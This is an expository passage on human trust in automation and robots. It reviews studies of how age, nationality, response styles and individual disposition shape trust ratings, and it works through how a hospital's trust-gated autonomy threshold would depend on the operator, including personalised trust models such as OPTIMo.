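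Which of the three groups people belonged to accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in their average ratings, but 57 per cent of the variation in how much higher they rated the working technology than the failing one. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points for age would therefore leave most of the difference between the groups in place.

A decline in working memory can't fully explain these results, although researchers have often used it to explain older adults' complacency because it makes a machine's faults harder to detect. The cadets were about 19 and showed the same pattern as older adults, and the stories described each failure outright. Pak and colleagues suggest that military training teaches cadets to treat automation as a teammate they are expected to trust, although they didn't measure this.

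The working and failing stories were also about different products, so existing opinions of those products could have affected the results. Someone who has relied on a weather radio for thirty years has good reason to keep trusting it after reading about one false alarm. Because participants didn't use any of the technology, the ratings can't show how they would have responded to a failure of their own machine.

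The difference between age groups also depended on the kind of technology. Older adults rated transport technology at 6.3 and students rated it at 5.0, perhaps because automation helps older people keep driving. For banking and health technology, the two groups' ratings differed by no more than about 0.2 points. An age correction based on ratings of cars may therefore be wrong for hospital equipment.

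The cadets rated systems that only give information at 5.8, higher than either of the other groups did, but rated systems that decide or act at 3.5, lower than either. Trust-gated autonomy often moves a machine from advising to acting, but a cadet's high trust in the machine as an adviser would be a poor guide to whether he wanted it to act alone.

By contrast, younger people were more confident in AI in a recent survey of 400 adults, reported in *Modeling public trust in AI cognitive capabilities* (Alruwaili, Alasmari and colleagues, 2025). Participants rated their confidence in AI's ability to make simple decisions, make complex decisions and recall information. Familiarity with AI accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in the three ratings by a standard measure, compared with 7.5 per cent for age. The participants were a convenience sample, and one test found the age difference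 most clearly for simple decisions, while another found no age difference for those decisions.

In some experiments, older people used a system instead of reading about one. Hoff and Bashir found only eight studies of ageing among the 127 they reviewed, and Pak and colleagues summarise the main finding as being that older adults tend to comply with automation and rely on it more. This finding concerns reliance, so it doesn't show that older adults trust automation more.

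There is no sound basis for assuming that older operators trust machines more or less than younger operators do. The possibility that they adjust their trust less to a machine's reliability deserves more attention, because the autonomy allocated by that trust would then depend less on how reliable the machine is. However, the clearest evidence for this possibility comes from stories.

Any age difference may also be out of date by the time a designer uses it. In 2012, young adults averaged 43.4 and older adults 47.3 on a questionnaire about complacency towards everyday automation, scored from 16 to 80. When Pak and colleagues used it again three years later with similar people from the same region, the averages were 51.5 and 50.6. Both age groups had become more complacent, and the gap between them had gone.

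### The same machine in three countries

In a large experiment on nationality, 120 students in each of the United States, Taiwan and Turkey used the same system to supervise five simulated drones. The students had to find targets in the drones' pictures and keep the drones from colliding, with an automated aid for each job.

*The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, by Chien, Lewis and colleagues, describes an experiment in which students used an automated target finder. It drew a box around anything it identified as a target, and the colour of the box showed how likely the identification was to be correct. Students could follow its advice, overrule it, or wait three seconds for a sharper picture. The target finder was 80 per cent reliable for half the students and 60 per cent reliable for the rest.

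Before they started, the students rated their trust in decision aids in general from 1 to 5. The Americans averaged 3.69, the Taiwanese 3.48 and the Turkish students 3.26. After using the target finder, the American and Taiwanese students trusted it about equally, and the Turkish students trusted it less in most comparisons. Across the whole sample, students trusted the more reliable version more.

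The published test statistics also allow a rough comparison of the effects of country and reliability on trust. Country accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in general trust before the task. It accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in trust in the target finder after a slow session and 2 per cent after a fast one. The difference between 80 and 60 per cent reliability accounted for about 3 per cent. Nationality and the 20-point difference in reliability were therefore both weak influences on trust.

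The students' behaviour didn't follow the same order as their ratings. Turkish students had the lowest general trust, but they asked for a sharper picture least often:

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trust before the task (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Requests for a sharper picture, as a share of targets | 48% | 51% | 42% |
| Wrong advice followed, as a share of decisions after the first failure | 33% | 34% | 45% |

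The Turkish students checked the least of the three groups, so an estimator that treated checking as a sign of distrust would rate them the most trusting. They also identified the fewest targets correctly, so being able to manage without checking doesn't explain why they checked less.

In *Influence of culture, transparency, trust, and degree of automation on automation use* (2020), an automatic planner asked students for permission to reroute a drone when two were about to collide. Some students used a version that didn't show the predicted collision, so they had to accept or refuse without seeing the reason. With this version, Taiwanese students accepted 11.25 new routes on average, while the American and Turkish students accepted 5.47.

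Yet the Taiwanese students trusted this planner about as much as the Americans did. An estimator that inferred trust from accepted suggestions would rate the Taiwanese students as much more trusting than the Americans. Which nationality got the most autonomy could therefore depend on the signal used: the Americans if the scheme used general trust ratings, the Turkish students if it counted checks, and the Taiwanese if it counted acceptances.

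Trust may also predict behaviour better in some countries than in others. For the same planner, the correlation between a student's trust and the number of routes they accepted was 0.44 in Turkey, 0.27 in the United States and 0.17 in Taiwan, where it was not significant. These differences could easily be due to chance, because only about thirty students per country used this version and the analysis seems to count each of them twice, once per session.

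When the screen highlighted the predicted collision, the American and Turkish students accepted more than twice as many routes, and the two countries no longer differed significantly. Part of the gap evidently came from how each group acted when it lacked information. A hospital could try the same remedy by having the robot show the reason for a proposed change of corridor.

### Explaining the national differences

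Chien and colleagues chose the countries to represent three types of culture. In "dignity" cultures such as the United States, people are supposed to trust others until they have reason not to. In "honour" cultures such as Turkey, people guard against being taken advantage of and are slower to trust. In "face" cultures such as Taiwan, stable hierarchies govern how people deal with each other, so operators may accept a machine's suggestions as coming from an authority.

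The order of the general trust ratings fits this theory, with the United States highest and Turkey lowest. The explanation for Taiwan is less convincing. On the index of deference to authority that the study cites, Turkey scores 66 and Taiwan 58. If deference made people accept unexplained suggestions, the Turkish students should have accepted at least as many as the Taiwanese students, but they accepted far fewer.

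The study used only one country for each type of culture, so any other difference between the countries could also have produced the result. The American students were studying information science, while the others were studying business. The Turkish students used a computer for about 18 hours a week, compared with 25 for the Americans and 31 for the Taiwanese. Familiarity with software may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of culture, and Chien and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such differences in computer skills and experience.

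### Attitudes towards AI in general

Surveys can reach more people than experiments, but their questions are usually about AI in the abstract. In *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026) asked 289 people in China and 288 in the United States to rate their trust in various people and two kinds of AI from 1 to 5. The two kinds were "embodied" AI, meaning physical machines such as robotic vacuum cleaners and military robots, and "disembodied" AI, meaning software such as chatbots.

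| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Family and close friends | 4.53 | 4.37 |
| Embodied AI | 4.05 | 3.46 |
| Disembodied AI | 3.87 | 3.26 |
| Ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Strangers | 2.34 | 2.29 |

Chinese and American participants both trusted AI less than the people closest to them and more than strangers. The Chinese participants trusted both kinds of AI about 0.6 points more than the Americans did. The two groups' ratings of other people were nearly the same, so the Chinese participants weren't simply giving higher ratings to everything.

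These ratings reflect a disposition to trust more than trust in a particular machine, since one participant may have been thinking of a vacuum cleaner and another of a military drone. Zhang and colleagues measured trust in each kind of AI with a single question. They recruited participants through online survey platforms, so the averages may not represent either country.

The result also shows why it is risky to treat a region as a single culture. The Chinese participants trusted AI more than the Americans did, whereas the Taiwanese students had trusted decision aids less than the American students did. The studies addressed different questions in different years, so their results don't contradict each other. But a designer who wanted a single offset for East Asian operators would get a positive value from the survey and a negative value from the experiment.

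### Whether equal scores mean equal trust

All these comparisons assume that a rating means the same thing in each group, which may not be true. Some people prefer the ends of a scale, others keep to the middle, and some tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Researchers call these habits response styles.

A simple model of a rating makes the problem clearer:

rating = intercept + loading × trust + random variation

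The intercept is the rating that someone with no trust would give, and the loading is how much the rating rises with each extra point of trust. Suppose that one group of operators uses the whole scale from 0 to 100, with an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1. Another group keeps to the middle, with an intercept of 30 and a loading of 0.4. If both groups trust a good robot at 80 and a bad one at 20, their average ratings are:

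| | Good robot | Bad robot | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group using the whole scale | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Group keeping to the middle | 62 | 38 | 50 |

The groups have the same trust and the same overall average, so comparing averages would not reveal a problem. But with the hospital's threshold of 65, the good robot works alone only for the first group. Someone in the second group would need a trust of 87.5 to give a rating of 65, because even complete trust would lead to a rating of only 70.

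A scale has measurement invariance if people with the same trust tend to give the same answers whichever group they belong to. Statisticians test in stages whether the same questions belong together in every group, then whether the loadings are equal (metric invariance), and then whether the intercepts are also equal (scalar invariance). With metric invariance, a ten-point drop in rating reflects the same loss of trust in each group. A shared threshold requires scalar invariance, because a rating of 65 otherwise may not reflect the same level of trust in each group.

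In *Cross-Country Validation of a Cultural Scale in Measuring Trust in Automation*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2015) developed a trust scale with American, German, Taiwanese and Turkish participants and concluded that it measured trust reliably across cultures. Reliability here means consistency, which is necessary but not enough, because a consistent scale can still give scores that are always too high.

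All nine statements in the general part of the scale used with the drone students are favourable to automation, for example "Using decision aids will improve my output quality." A person who tends to agree with any statement would therefore get a high trust score. Including some unfavourable statements would help separate this tendency from trust.

The average of the nine answers also conceals different patterns:

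| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | 3.58 | 3.77 | 3.53 |
| Quality of the information provided | 4.02 | 3.82 | 3.07 |
| Usefulness for the task and workload | 3.46 | 2.86 | 3.18 |

The American and Turkish students expected almost equally good performance from decision aids. About three quarters of the gap between their overall scores came from the statements about information. The Taiwanese students scored highest on performance and lowest on usefulness, so weighting the three parts differently could change how the countries rank. A gate should arguably give most weight to expected performance, where the groups differed least.

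Zhang and colleagues give a plainer example of a scale that didn't work equally well in two countries. Their four questions on the propensity to trust other people had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.72 in China but 0.26 in the United States. Alpha measures how closely the answers to a set of questions go together, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The American answers were so loosely related that their total hardly measured a single tendency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Chinese participants may have taken a statement about preferring to trust, even when it has drawbacks, to be about how one ought to behave, while Americans took it to be about when trust is beneficial.

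Age comparisons have the same weakness. Alruwaili and colleagues didn't test for measurement invariance and warn that some differences between their groups may come from the scale. Behavioural signals need a similar check, because a request for a sharper picture may reflect distrust in one group and conscientiousness in another.

### One threshold for different groups

Suppose that a gate used the drone students' general trust ratings to decide how much autonomy a new system should have on its first day. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed with the same spread in each country, the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.58. The share of students for whom the system would act alone is then:

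| Threshold | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 63% | 49% | 34% |
| 4.0 | 30% | 19% | 10% |

The American and Turkish averages are less than half a point apart, but with the lower threshold an American student would be nearly twice as likely as a Turkish student to get an autonomous system, even though the system is the same for both. With the higher threshold, the American student would be about three times as likely. Raising the threshold for safety would therefore make the allocation more unequal in relative terms.

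The same figures show that nationality predicts little about one person's trust. With the threshold at 3.5, a third of the Turkish students would get the autonomous system and more than a third of the Americans would not. About 92 per cent of the variation in general trust was between students from the same country. In *Relation between trust attitudes towards automation, Hofstede's cultural dimensions* (2016), Chien, Lewis and colleagues likewise found that individual differences affected trust in all three countries. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, country accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in trust in embodied AI. If those ratings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen American would trust embodied AI more than a randomly chosen Chinese participant about a third of the time.

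The hospital could lower the threshold for Turkish operators by 0.43 points, the difference between the two averages, so that the gate opened equally often for both groups. If the difference came only from response style, this would remove an unfair disadvantage. If the Turkish operators actually trusted the system less, it would give the system more autonomy than many of them wanted. In either case, the gate would still be closed for a wary American, while a Turkish operator who was already more trusting than most Americans would get a lower threshold she didn't need.

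## How much of the allocation depends on the operator

Age and country each explain only a small part of why operators' trust differs. To find out how much its gate depends on the operator, the hospital has to compare the total variation in trust between operators, whatever its cause, with the variation due to the robots.

### Splitting trust into parts

A simple model divides an operator's trust into a part that depends on the system, a part that depends on the person, and a remainder:

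trust = a + b × reliability + operator offset + residual

The average operator's trust in a system is a + b × reliability, where b is how strongly trust responds to reliability. In this model, each operator's offset from this average is the same for every system. The residual covers everything else, such as the operator's mood, a recent failure or a carelessly chosen number.

In this invented example, trust runs from 0 to 1, a is 0.2 and b is 0.5. The offsets follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15, so about two thirds of operators are within 0.15 of the average. The residual is zero for now, and the gate opens when trust is above 0.6.

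The average operator's trust in a 70 per cent reliable robot is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, so the gate opens only for the 37 per cent of operators whose offset is above 0.05. For a 90 per cent reliable robot, the average is 0.65 and the gate opens for 63 per cent. The improvement in reliability therefore changes the outcome for 26 per cent of operators. Another 37 per cent would let either robot work alone, and the remaining 37 per cent would let neither.

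An operator whose tendency to trust is one standard deviation above average lets any robot work alone if it is more than 50 per cent reliable. An operator one standard deviation below average never lets a robot work alone, because even a perfect robot would raise their trust to only 0.55.

We can also compare variances. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The variance of the offsets is 0.15², or 0.0225. If half the robots are 70 per cent reliable and half are 90 per cent reliable, the average operator's trust is 0.05 above or below 0.60, which gives a variance of 0.0025. The operator's share of the total is:

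0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0025) = 90 per cent

Suppose the same operators work with equal numbers of robots that are 30, 60 and 90 per cent reliable. The average operator's trust in them is 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65 respectively. These averages have a variance of 0.015, so the operator's share falls to 60 per cent. The gate would treat at least some of the robots differently for 58 per cent of operators, up from 26 per cent. Because the operator's share changes with the robots even when the operators are the same, no single percentage describes how much trust depends on the operator in every setting.

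The percentages also depend on the residual. If it also has a standard deviation of 0.15, then for the 70 and 90 per cent reliable robots, operators account for 47 per cent of the variation in single ratings, the residual for 47 per cent and the robots for 5 per cent. If the hospital averaged nine ratings from each operator for each robot, the residual variance would be divided by nine, and operators would account for 82 per cent of the variation and the robots for 9 per cent. Averaging makes the gate steadier, but operators still contribute nine times as much variance as the robots, because each operator's offset is present in every rating and averaging does not reduce it.

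That calculation assumes the residual in one rating is unrelated to the residual in the next. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes a pattern that breaks this assumption. Participants' trust tended to build up at first, fall sharply when they saw that the automation was imperfect, and then partly recover. Nine ratings taken soon after a first failure would all be low, so averaging them would not help much.

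### The intraclass correlation

Researchers who have several ratings from each person can estimate how much of the variation is between people with the intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

The share of the variance in ratings that lies between people is 0 if everyone has the same average, and 1 if each person always gives the same rating but different people give different ones. Anna rated the hospital's two robots at 80 and 70, and Ben rated them at 60 and 50. Their averages are 75 and 55, each ten points from the overall mean of 65, so the variance between them is 100. Each rating is five points from that person's own average, so the variance within them is 25. The total variance is 125, so the share between people is 100/125, or 80 per cent.

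The meaning of this figure depends on the study's design. Anna and Ben each rated both robots, so the effect of reliability is part of the variation within people. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), each participant rated their trust in a decision aid after each of 40 trials, but the aid was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable depending on the participant. With this design, the raw intraclass correlation would include the effect of reliability in the differences between people, unless the researchers removed it first.

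### What repeated ratings show

The most useful figure comes from *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019), in which 86 younger and 52 older adults read eight short scenarios about someone travelling in a self-driving car. The car either completed the trip or failed, the journey was more or less risky, and the traveller either had a physical impairment or didn't. In one failure, the car missed a road closure, hit some cones and parked itself. Participants rated how much they would trust the car in each scenario, from 1 to 7.

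A third of the variation in these ratings (33 per cent) was between people and 67 per cent was within them. The three features of the scenarios, including how they combined, explained 29 per cent of the variation within people. That is about 20 per cent of all the variation:

| Source of variation | Share of all variation in trust |
|---|---|
| Stable differences between people | 33% |
| Success or failure, risk and impairment together | 20% |
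| Everything else | 47% |

The car's success or failure was only one of the three features, so it accounted for at most 20 per cent. Differences between people therefore mattered more than the car's performance, even though every participant read about both successes and failures. But participants only imagined using the car, and each scenario described a single trip. If they had watched one car fail on half its trips and another succeed on nearly all of them, performance might have accounted for more.

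The last row of the table may also include some differences between people. The model gave each person an offset, but apart from a comparison of age groups, it treated a failure as lowering everyone's trust equally. If failures affected some people more than others, that variation would be in the last row. Failures did lower younger adults' trust more than older adults' trust.

In *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025), 45 people rated their trust before and after an experiment with an AI driving assistant. Average trust rose from 50.7 to 60.0, and the two ratings correlated at 0.61. These figures imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.60 once the average rise is removed. The participants' trust was no more alike after the experiment than before, with a standard deviation of 12.2 at the start and 15.2 at the end.

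Two studies of trust between people or in institutions show how much the share of variation that is between people depends on what changes between ratings. In *The paradoxical decline and growth of trust*, participants invested money over 15 rounds of a game that included a breach of trust and a repair, and 25 per cent of the variation in their investments was between people. *A longitudinal and experimental study of the impact of knowledge* repeated a survey several times and found that 66 per cent of the variation in trust in an institution was between people. We expect stable differences between people to matter less in a game designed to make trust fall and rise.

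The same survey found a share of 60 per cent for dispositional trust itself. Either this disposition changes over time or the questions measured it imprecisely. An operator offset that the hospital measured only once might therefore be wrong from the start, or out of date by the time the gate used it.

*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), another robot study, gives a rougher indication. It compared a robot that responded to its human partner with one that didn't, using two trust questionnaires. The predictors in its statistical model, such as which robot people met, explained 16 per cent of the variation on one questionnaire and 21 per cent on the other. Adding random effects raised these figures to 64 and 42 per cent. Some of the increase probably comes from differences between people, but random effects can also include differences between questionnaire items, so the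 increase isn't an intraclass correlation for operators.

The choice of questionnaire may affect who seems trusting. *Multilevel Confirmatory Factor Analysis Reveals Two Distinct Human–Automation Trust Constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2025) compared two common scales for trust in automation and found them only weakly related. One separates trust from distrust, while the other covers the automation's performance, process and purpose. Ben could be well below average on one scale and near the average on the other, so his offset depends partly on which scale is used.

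### Why the meta-analyses seem to disagree

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, concluded that a robot's performance had the greatest association with trust, and they found little evidence that human characteristics had any effect:

| | Average correlation with trust | Average effect in experiments (Cohen's d) |
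|---|---|---|
| Robot performance, such as reliability | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Other robot attributes, such as personality | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Environment, such as the task | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Human factors | 0.09 | −0.02 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

Human factors can have little effect on trust in the meta-analysis even if a third or more of the variation in trust is between people. The meta-analysis averages the effects of particular characteristics that researchers chose to study, while the intraclass correlation includes every stable difference between people, even if nobody knows its cause.

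Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains. A correlation of 0.09 explains only 0.8 per cent, but forty traits that were unrelated to one another and each had this correlation with trust would together explain 32 per cent, about as much as differences between people explained in Rovira and colleagues' study. The number forty is only illustrative. An operator's offset could also come from a few strong influences that nobody has measured, such as a bad experience with a particular machine.

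In a study by Rovira and colleagues, complacency towards automation clearly predicted how much people trusted a car, but it explained little of the variation between them. People who scored one standard deviation (about five points) higher on a complacency questionnaire trusted the car about 0.37 points more. This effect was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small compared with the standard deviation of people's stable levels of trust, which was about one point. Rovira and colleagues report that age group and complacency together accounted for 3 per cent of the variation between people. Their published variances give about 11 per cent if the comparison is with the model that already included the scenarios.

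Other studies had similar results. In *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (2023), participants rated their trust after each trial of an online task. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.212 with their scores on a questionnaire about trust in automation, which would explain about 4.5 per cent of the variation. (The text describes the correlation as negative but gives a positive number; the percentage is the same either way.) In the study of the driving assistant, neither age nor gender correlated significantly with trust, although people's ratings before and after were clearly related.

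An average can also be small because a trait has different effects in different studies. The correlations that averaged 0.09 for human factors had a variance of 0.14, when chance alone would have produced about 0.02. Some of these characteristics may therefore have had substantial effects that partly cancelled out. The correlations for robot performance varied even more, so the same may be true of them.

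Some of these averages are based on few studies. The experimental averages for human factors and robot performance each come from only two. The two human-factors studies found effects of +0.01 and −0.88, so an average of −0.02 means the second had only about 3 per cent of the weight. Hancock and colleagues warn against concluding that human characteristics are unimportant, and they list propensity to trust, training and self-confidence among the subjects that needed more research.

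Later meta-analyses found more evidence for human factors. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* summarizes two of them. Schaefer and colleagues found that user-related factors affected trust in automation, and a newer meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues found significant human factors but still gave more weight to the robot. One of the human factors in the newer analysis, satisfaction with the interaction, is hardly a disposition, because people tend to be satisfied with a robot that works well. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, which combines data from 65 articles, found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust.

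The hospital can't take its operator share from any of these results, because the effect of performance in an experiment depends on how different the researchers made the robots. The hospital may be choosing between robots that differ only slightly, such as ones that are 88 and 92 per cent reliable.

### Differences that trust ratings miss

The comparison so far is based on the assumption that people who trust a system equally want it to have the same autonomy. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, tested how closely trust and desired autonomy are related. They had 56 people at an Italian technical university watch seven short videos, answer a question about each and inspect an answer that supposedly came from an AI. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 4, then chose whether they would reject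 the AI's help on a similar task in future, use it and check the result, or delegate the task fully.

The analysis separated each person's average trust from how far each rating was above or below that average. The odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher when a person's trust was one point above their own average, and about 80 times higher for a person whose average was one point above another's.

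We would expect a gap in this direction if disposition confounded trust and delegation in the strict sense. However, both estimates have wide margins of error (7 to 31 and 28 to 231). A single rating is also noisier than an average of seven, which would make the within-person effect look weaker than it is.

After Chiatti and colleagues controlled for trust and the study conditions, people still differed greatly in how willing they were to delegate. A person one standard deviation more willing than average chose as if their trust were about 1.6 points higher on a scale that spans four points. By a standard conversion for this kind of model, about 85 per cent of the remaining variation in delegation was between people. These estimates are imprecise because each person made only seven choices.

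Participants gave one of the two highest trust ratings in 217 of the 392 trials, but they chose full delegation in only 45 of those 217. A gate that gave the AI full autonomy at those ratings would have given it more autonomy than the participant chose about four times out of five. The choices had no consequences, though, and people might check less when checking takes real time.

### Who stays in the data

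The hospital could try to estimate the operator's share from its own records, but operators who don't trust a robot may avoid using it and so be missing from those records. Hancock and colleagues describe a robot system called SWORD that was sent to Iraq in 2007 but never used in the field, because soldiers didn't trust it after malfunctions made it move unexpectedly. They also describe a bomb disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions. Records of robots used in the field would cover the unit that trusted its robot but leave out the soldiers who distrusted SWORD.

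Returning to the invented example, suppose that operators stop using a robot when their trust in it is 0.5 or lower:

| | Robot with 70% reliability | Robot with 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Operators who keep using it | 63% | 84% |
| Average trust of all operators | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Average trust of those who keep using it | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Gate opens, among all operators | 37% | 63% |
| Gate opens, among those who keep using it | 59% | 75% |

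Records from the operators who stayed understate the influence of both reliability and disposition. The better robot seems to earn only 0.05 more trust than the worse one, although the true difference is 0.10. Operators also look more alike than they are, with the standard deviation of their offsets falling from 0.15 to about 0.10 for the worse robot and 0.12 for the better one. The records also make the gate seem to open for a larger share of operators than it would, because they leave out the operators for whom it would have stayed closed.

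When operators choose between products, self-selection can make the system seem more influential than it is. If trusting people prefer the more autonomous of two equally reliable robots, that robot will get higher ratings, and its makers may attribute those ratings to the design.

Experiments also lose participants. Of the 101 people who completed Chiatti and colleagues' consent and screening questionnaire, 56 finished the study and were included in the analysis. The hospital can reduce this problem by using a rota to assign operators to robots and recording every shift that someone swaps or refuses.

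### Whether anyone has tested a gate directly

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether the autonomy a trust gate allocates depends on the operator's tendency to trust. Such a test would measure that tendency beforehand, then compare how much autonomy the same system received from each operator. The known tests of trust-gated schemes compare one policy with another, so the claim that allocation depends on the operator still rests on combining separate findings about trust, reliance and thresholds.

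*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) simulates a robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. The robot can try on its own or ask the human supervisor to steer its arm, and the supervisor can interrupt an attempt. It infers the supervisor's trust from behaviour such as interruptions and uses it to decide when to ask for help. This policy performed better than one that ignored trust, but we can't tell from that comparison whether wary supervisors got a less autonomous robot than trusting supervisors did.

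The scoring suggests that they could. The team gets 3 points if the robot succeeds alone, loses 4 if it fails, gets 1 if it asks for help and gets nothing if the supervisor interrupts. Let p be the robot's chance of success and h the chance that the supervisor lets it try. If the robot considers only the next object, it should act alone when:

h × (3p − 4(1 − p)) > 1

A robot with a 90 per cent chance of success should act on its own only if h is above 43 per cent. It would constantly ask for help from a supervisor who lets it try 30 per cent of the time, but would act autonomously with one who lets it try 60 per cent of the time. If the chance of success is 75 per cent, h has to be above 80 per cent. If the chance of success is below about 71 per cent, the robot should ask however trusting the supervisor is, so disposition affects the decision only when the robot is fairly reliable. Mangalindan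 and colleagues' actual policy also plans for later objects and for changes in trust, which would shift these limits.

The closest study to a direct test is *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021). Its 20 participants worked with a robot whose level of autonomy could change during the task. In one condition only the human could change the level, and in the other the robot could too. The researchers measured locus of control, which is how far people believe they control what happens to them.

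When only the human could change the robot's autonomy level, people with a more internal locus of control (a stronger belief in their own control over events) trusted the robot less, with a correlation of −0.67. In the other condition, locus of control had no significant correlation with trust or anything else. The robot didn't set its autonomy from an estimate of trust, so the study didn't test autonomy allocated by trust. Each condition apparently had ten people, so only correlations stronger than about 0.65 could reach significance. The researchers also checked several correlations, so one strong result could be due to chance.

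A proper test would need many more people. If the true correlation between propensity to trust and the share of time that a robot worked alone were 0.2, researchers would need about 194 operators for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Each operator would have to work with at least two robots of different reliability, so that researchers could compare the effect of the person with that of the machine. They would also need a second group whose robots' autonomy didn't depend on trust. Comparing the groups would show whether allocating autonomy by trust widens the differences between operators by keeping wary ones from seeing the robot work alone.

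## Personalised trust models

A trust estimator that uses the same parameters for everyone can misclassify a personal habit as a lack of trust, for example when an operator takes over because they enjoy steering. A model fitted to that operator can learn the habit.

But a more accurate estimate of trust doesn't necessarily make autonomy depend more on the robot. We can write the number that reaches the allocation rule as:

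estimated trust = average operator's trust + operator offset + residual + estimation error

Personalisation reduces the estimation error but does not change the operator offset. As a model estimates Ben's trust more accurately, its input to the gate reflects his wariness more closely.

### A separate network for each supervisor

OPTIMo, the model in Xu's thesis, trains a separate dynamic Bayesian network for each supervisor. Such a network sets out which variables influence which, attaches probabilities to the links, and repeats the pattern at every time step. OPTIMo divides the interaction into short time windows. From one window to the next, it expects trust to change with the robot's performance:

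expected trust = previous trust + w₁ + w₂ × performance + w₃ × change in performance

The robot estimates its own performance from how often its navigation software fails to produce a command. The trust model's weights are specific to each supervisor, so one person's trust can drift upwards by itself while another's depends mostly on the latest change.

OPTIMo then compares each possible level of trust with what the supervisor did, and lowers the probability of levels that don't fit. For interventions, it uses the same function S as Chen and colleagues' model:

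P(intervene) = S(m + u × trust + v × change in trust + x × outside cause)

An outside cause might be a gust of wind or a new target for the robot. The term m is the supervisor's bias towards stepping in, which Xu describes as a predisposition to micromanage.

Suppose that u is −6, trust is steady and there is no outside cause. Two supervisors both trust the robot at 0.8, but m is 3 for one and 5 for the other. The first will intervene in 14 per cent of windows and the second in 55 per cent. A shared model with m fixed at 3 would estimate the second supervisor's trust at only about 0.47. A personal model would estimate it correctly, so a gate with a threshold of 0.65 would open for both. Personalisation can therefore remove a difference between operators when it lies in how they behave at a given level of trust.

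OPTIMo needs a lot of feedback to learn these parameters. In Xu's study, 21 people supervised a simulated drone as it followed highways, coastlines and other boundaries. After some practice, each person did ten one-minute sessions and rated their trust after each. During the sessions, the gamepad vibrated to remind them to report every five to ten seconds whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Each person therefore gave ten ratings and perhaps a hundred button presses. Some people pressed the wrong button in their haste, so OPTIMo allows for mistakes.

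Xu reports that trained versions of OPTIMo predicted supervisors' ratings more accurately than several earlier models. OPTIMo's typical error of 0.139 in Guo and Yang's comparison is a poor guide to its accuracy because they left out interventions. In Xu's study, interventions were much more closely related to trust than the robot's failures were.

The 21 supervisors did the same sessions in the same order, yet their ratings differed greatly. The published test statistics imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.6, so roughly three fifths of the variation in ratings was between people. Xu attributes the ratings mainly to supervisors' personality and propensity to trust, and sees this as a reason to personalise the model. The analysis shows only that people differed, and some of the differences may have come from how they used the rating scale. Whatever their cause, a model has to account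 for these differences to reproduce the ratings accurately.

### Starting from earlier operators

A hospital with a new supervisor doesn't have to start from nothing if other people have already worked with the robot. Guo and Yang first fit the Beta model to each earlier operator, which shows how common different values of the four parameters are. They then look for values that both explain the new person's ratings and are plausible given the earlier operators. This method is called maximum a posteriori estimation. It chooses the parameters that maximise:

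log P(ratings given the parameters) + log P(parameters among earlier operators)

With few ratings, the second term dominates and the model treats the newcomer much like everyone else. The first term comes to dominate as ratings accumulate.

A simpler case with one parameter shows what this does to a gate. Suppose that operators' trust in the hospital's robot averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and that one person's ratings scatter around their own trust by the same amount. After n ratings, the best estimate is:

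estimate = (70 + n × the person's average rating) / (n + 1)

If Anna's ratings average 80 and Ben's average 60, and these averages reflect their trust, the estimates are:

| Ratings from each operator | Estimate for Anna | Estimate for Ben | Error for each | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 75 | 65 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 78 | 62 | 2 | 16 |
| 9 | 79 | 61 | 1 | 18 |

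Before the first rating, both trust estimates are off by ten points, and the robot may work alone for both operators because 70 is above the threshold of 65. After Ben's first rating, it may no longer work alone for him. By the ninth rating, the estimates are almost perfect and the allocation rule reflects nearly all of the original 20-point difference between the operators, although the hospital has learned nothing new about the robot.

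Guo and Yang tested the full model by treating each of their 39 participants in turn as the newcomer and the other 38 as earlier operators. They tried several schedules of ratings over the 100 trials:

| Ratings at the start | Later ratings | Total before the last trial | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | every 2 trials | 54 | 0.059 |
| 10 | every 5 trials | 27 | 0.064 |
| 10 | every 10 trials | 18 | 0.072 |
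| 10 | every 25 trials | 13 | 0.085 |
| 5 | every 10 trials | 14 | 0.076 |
| 20 | every 10 trials | 27 | 0.071 |
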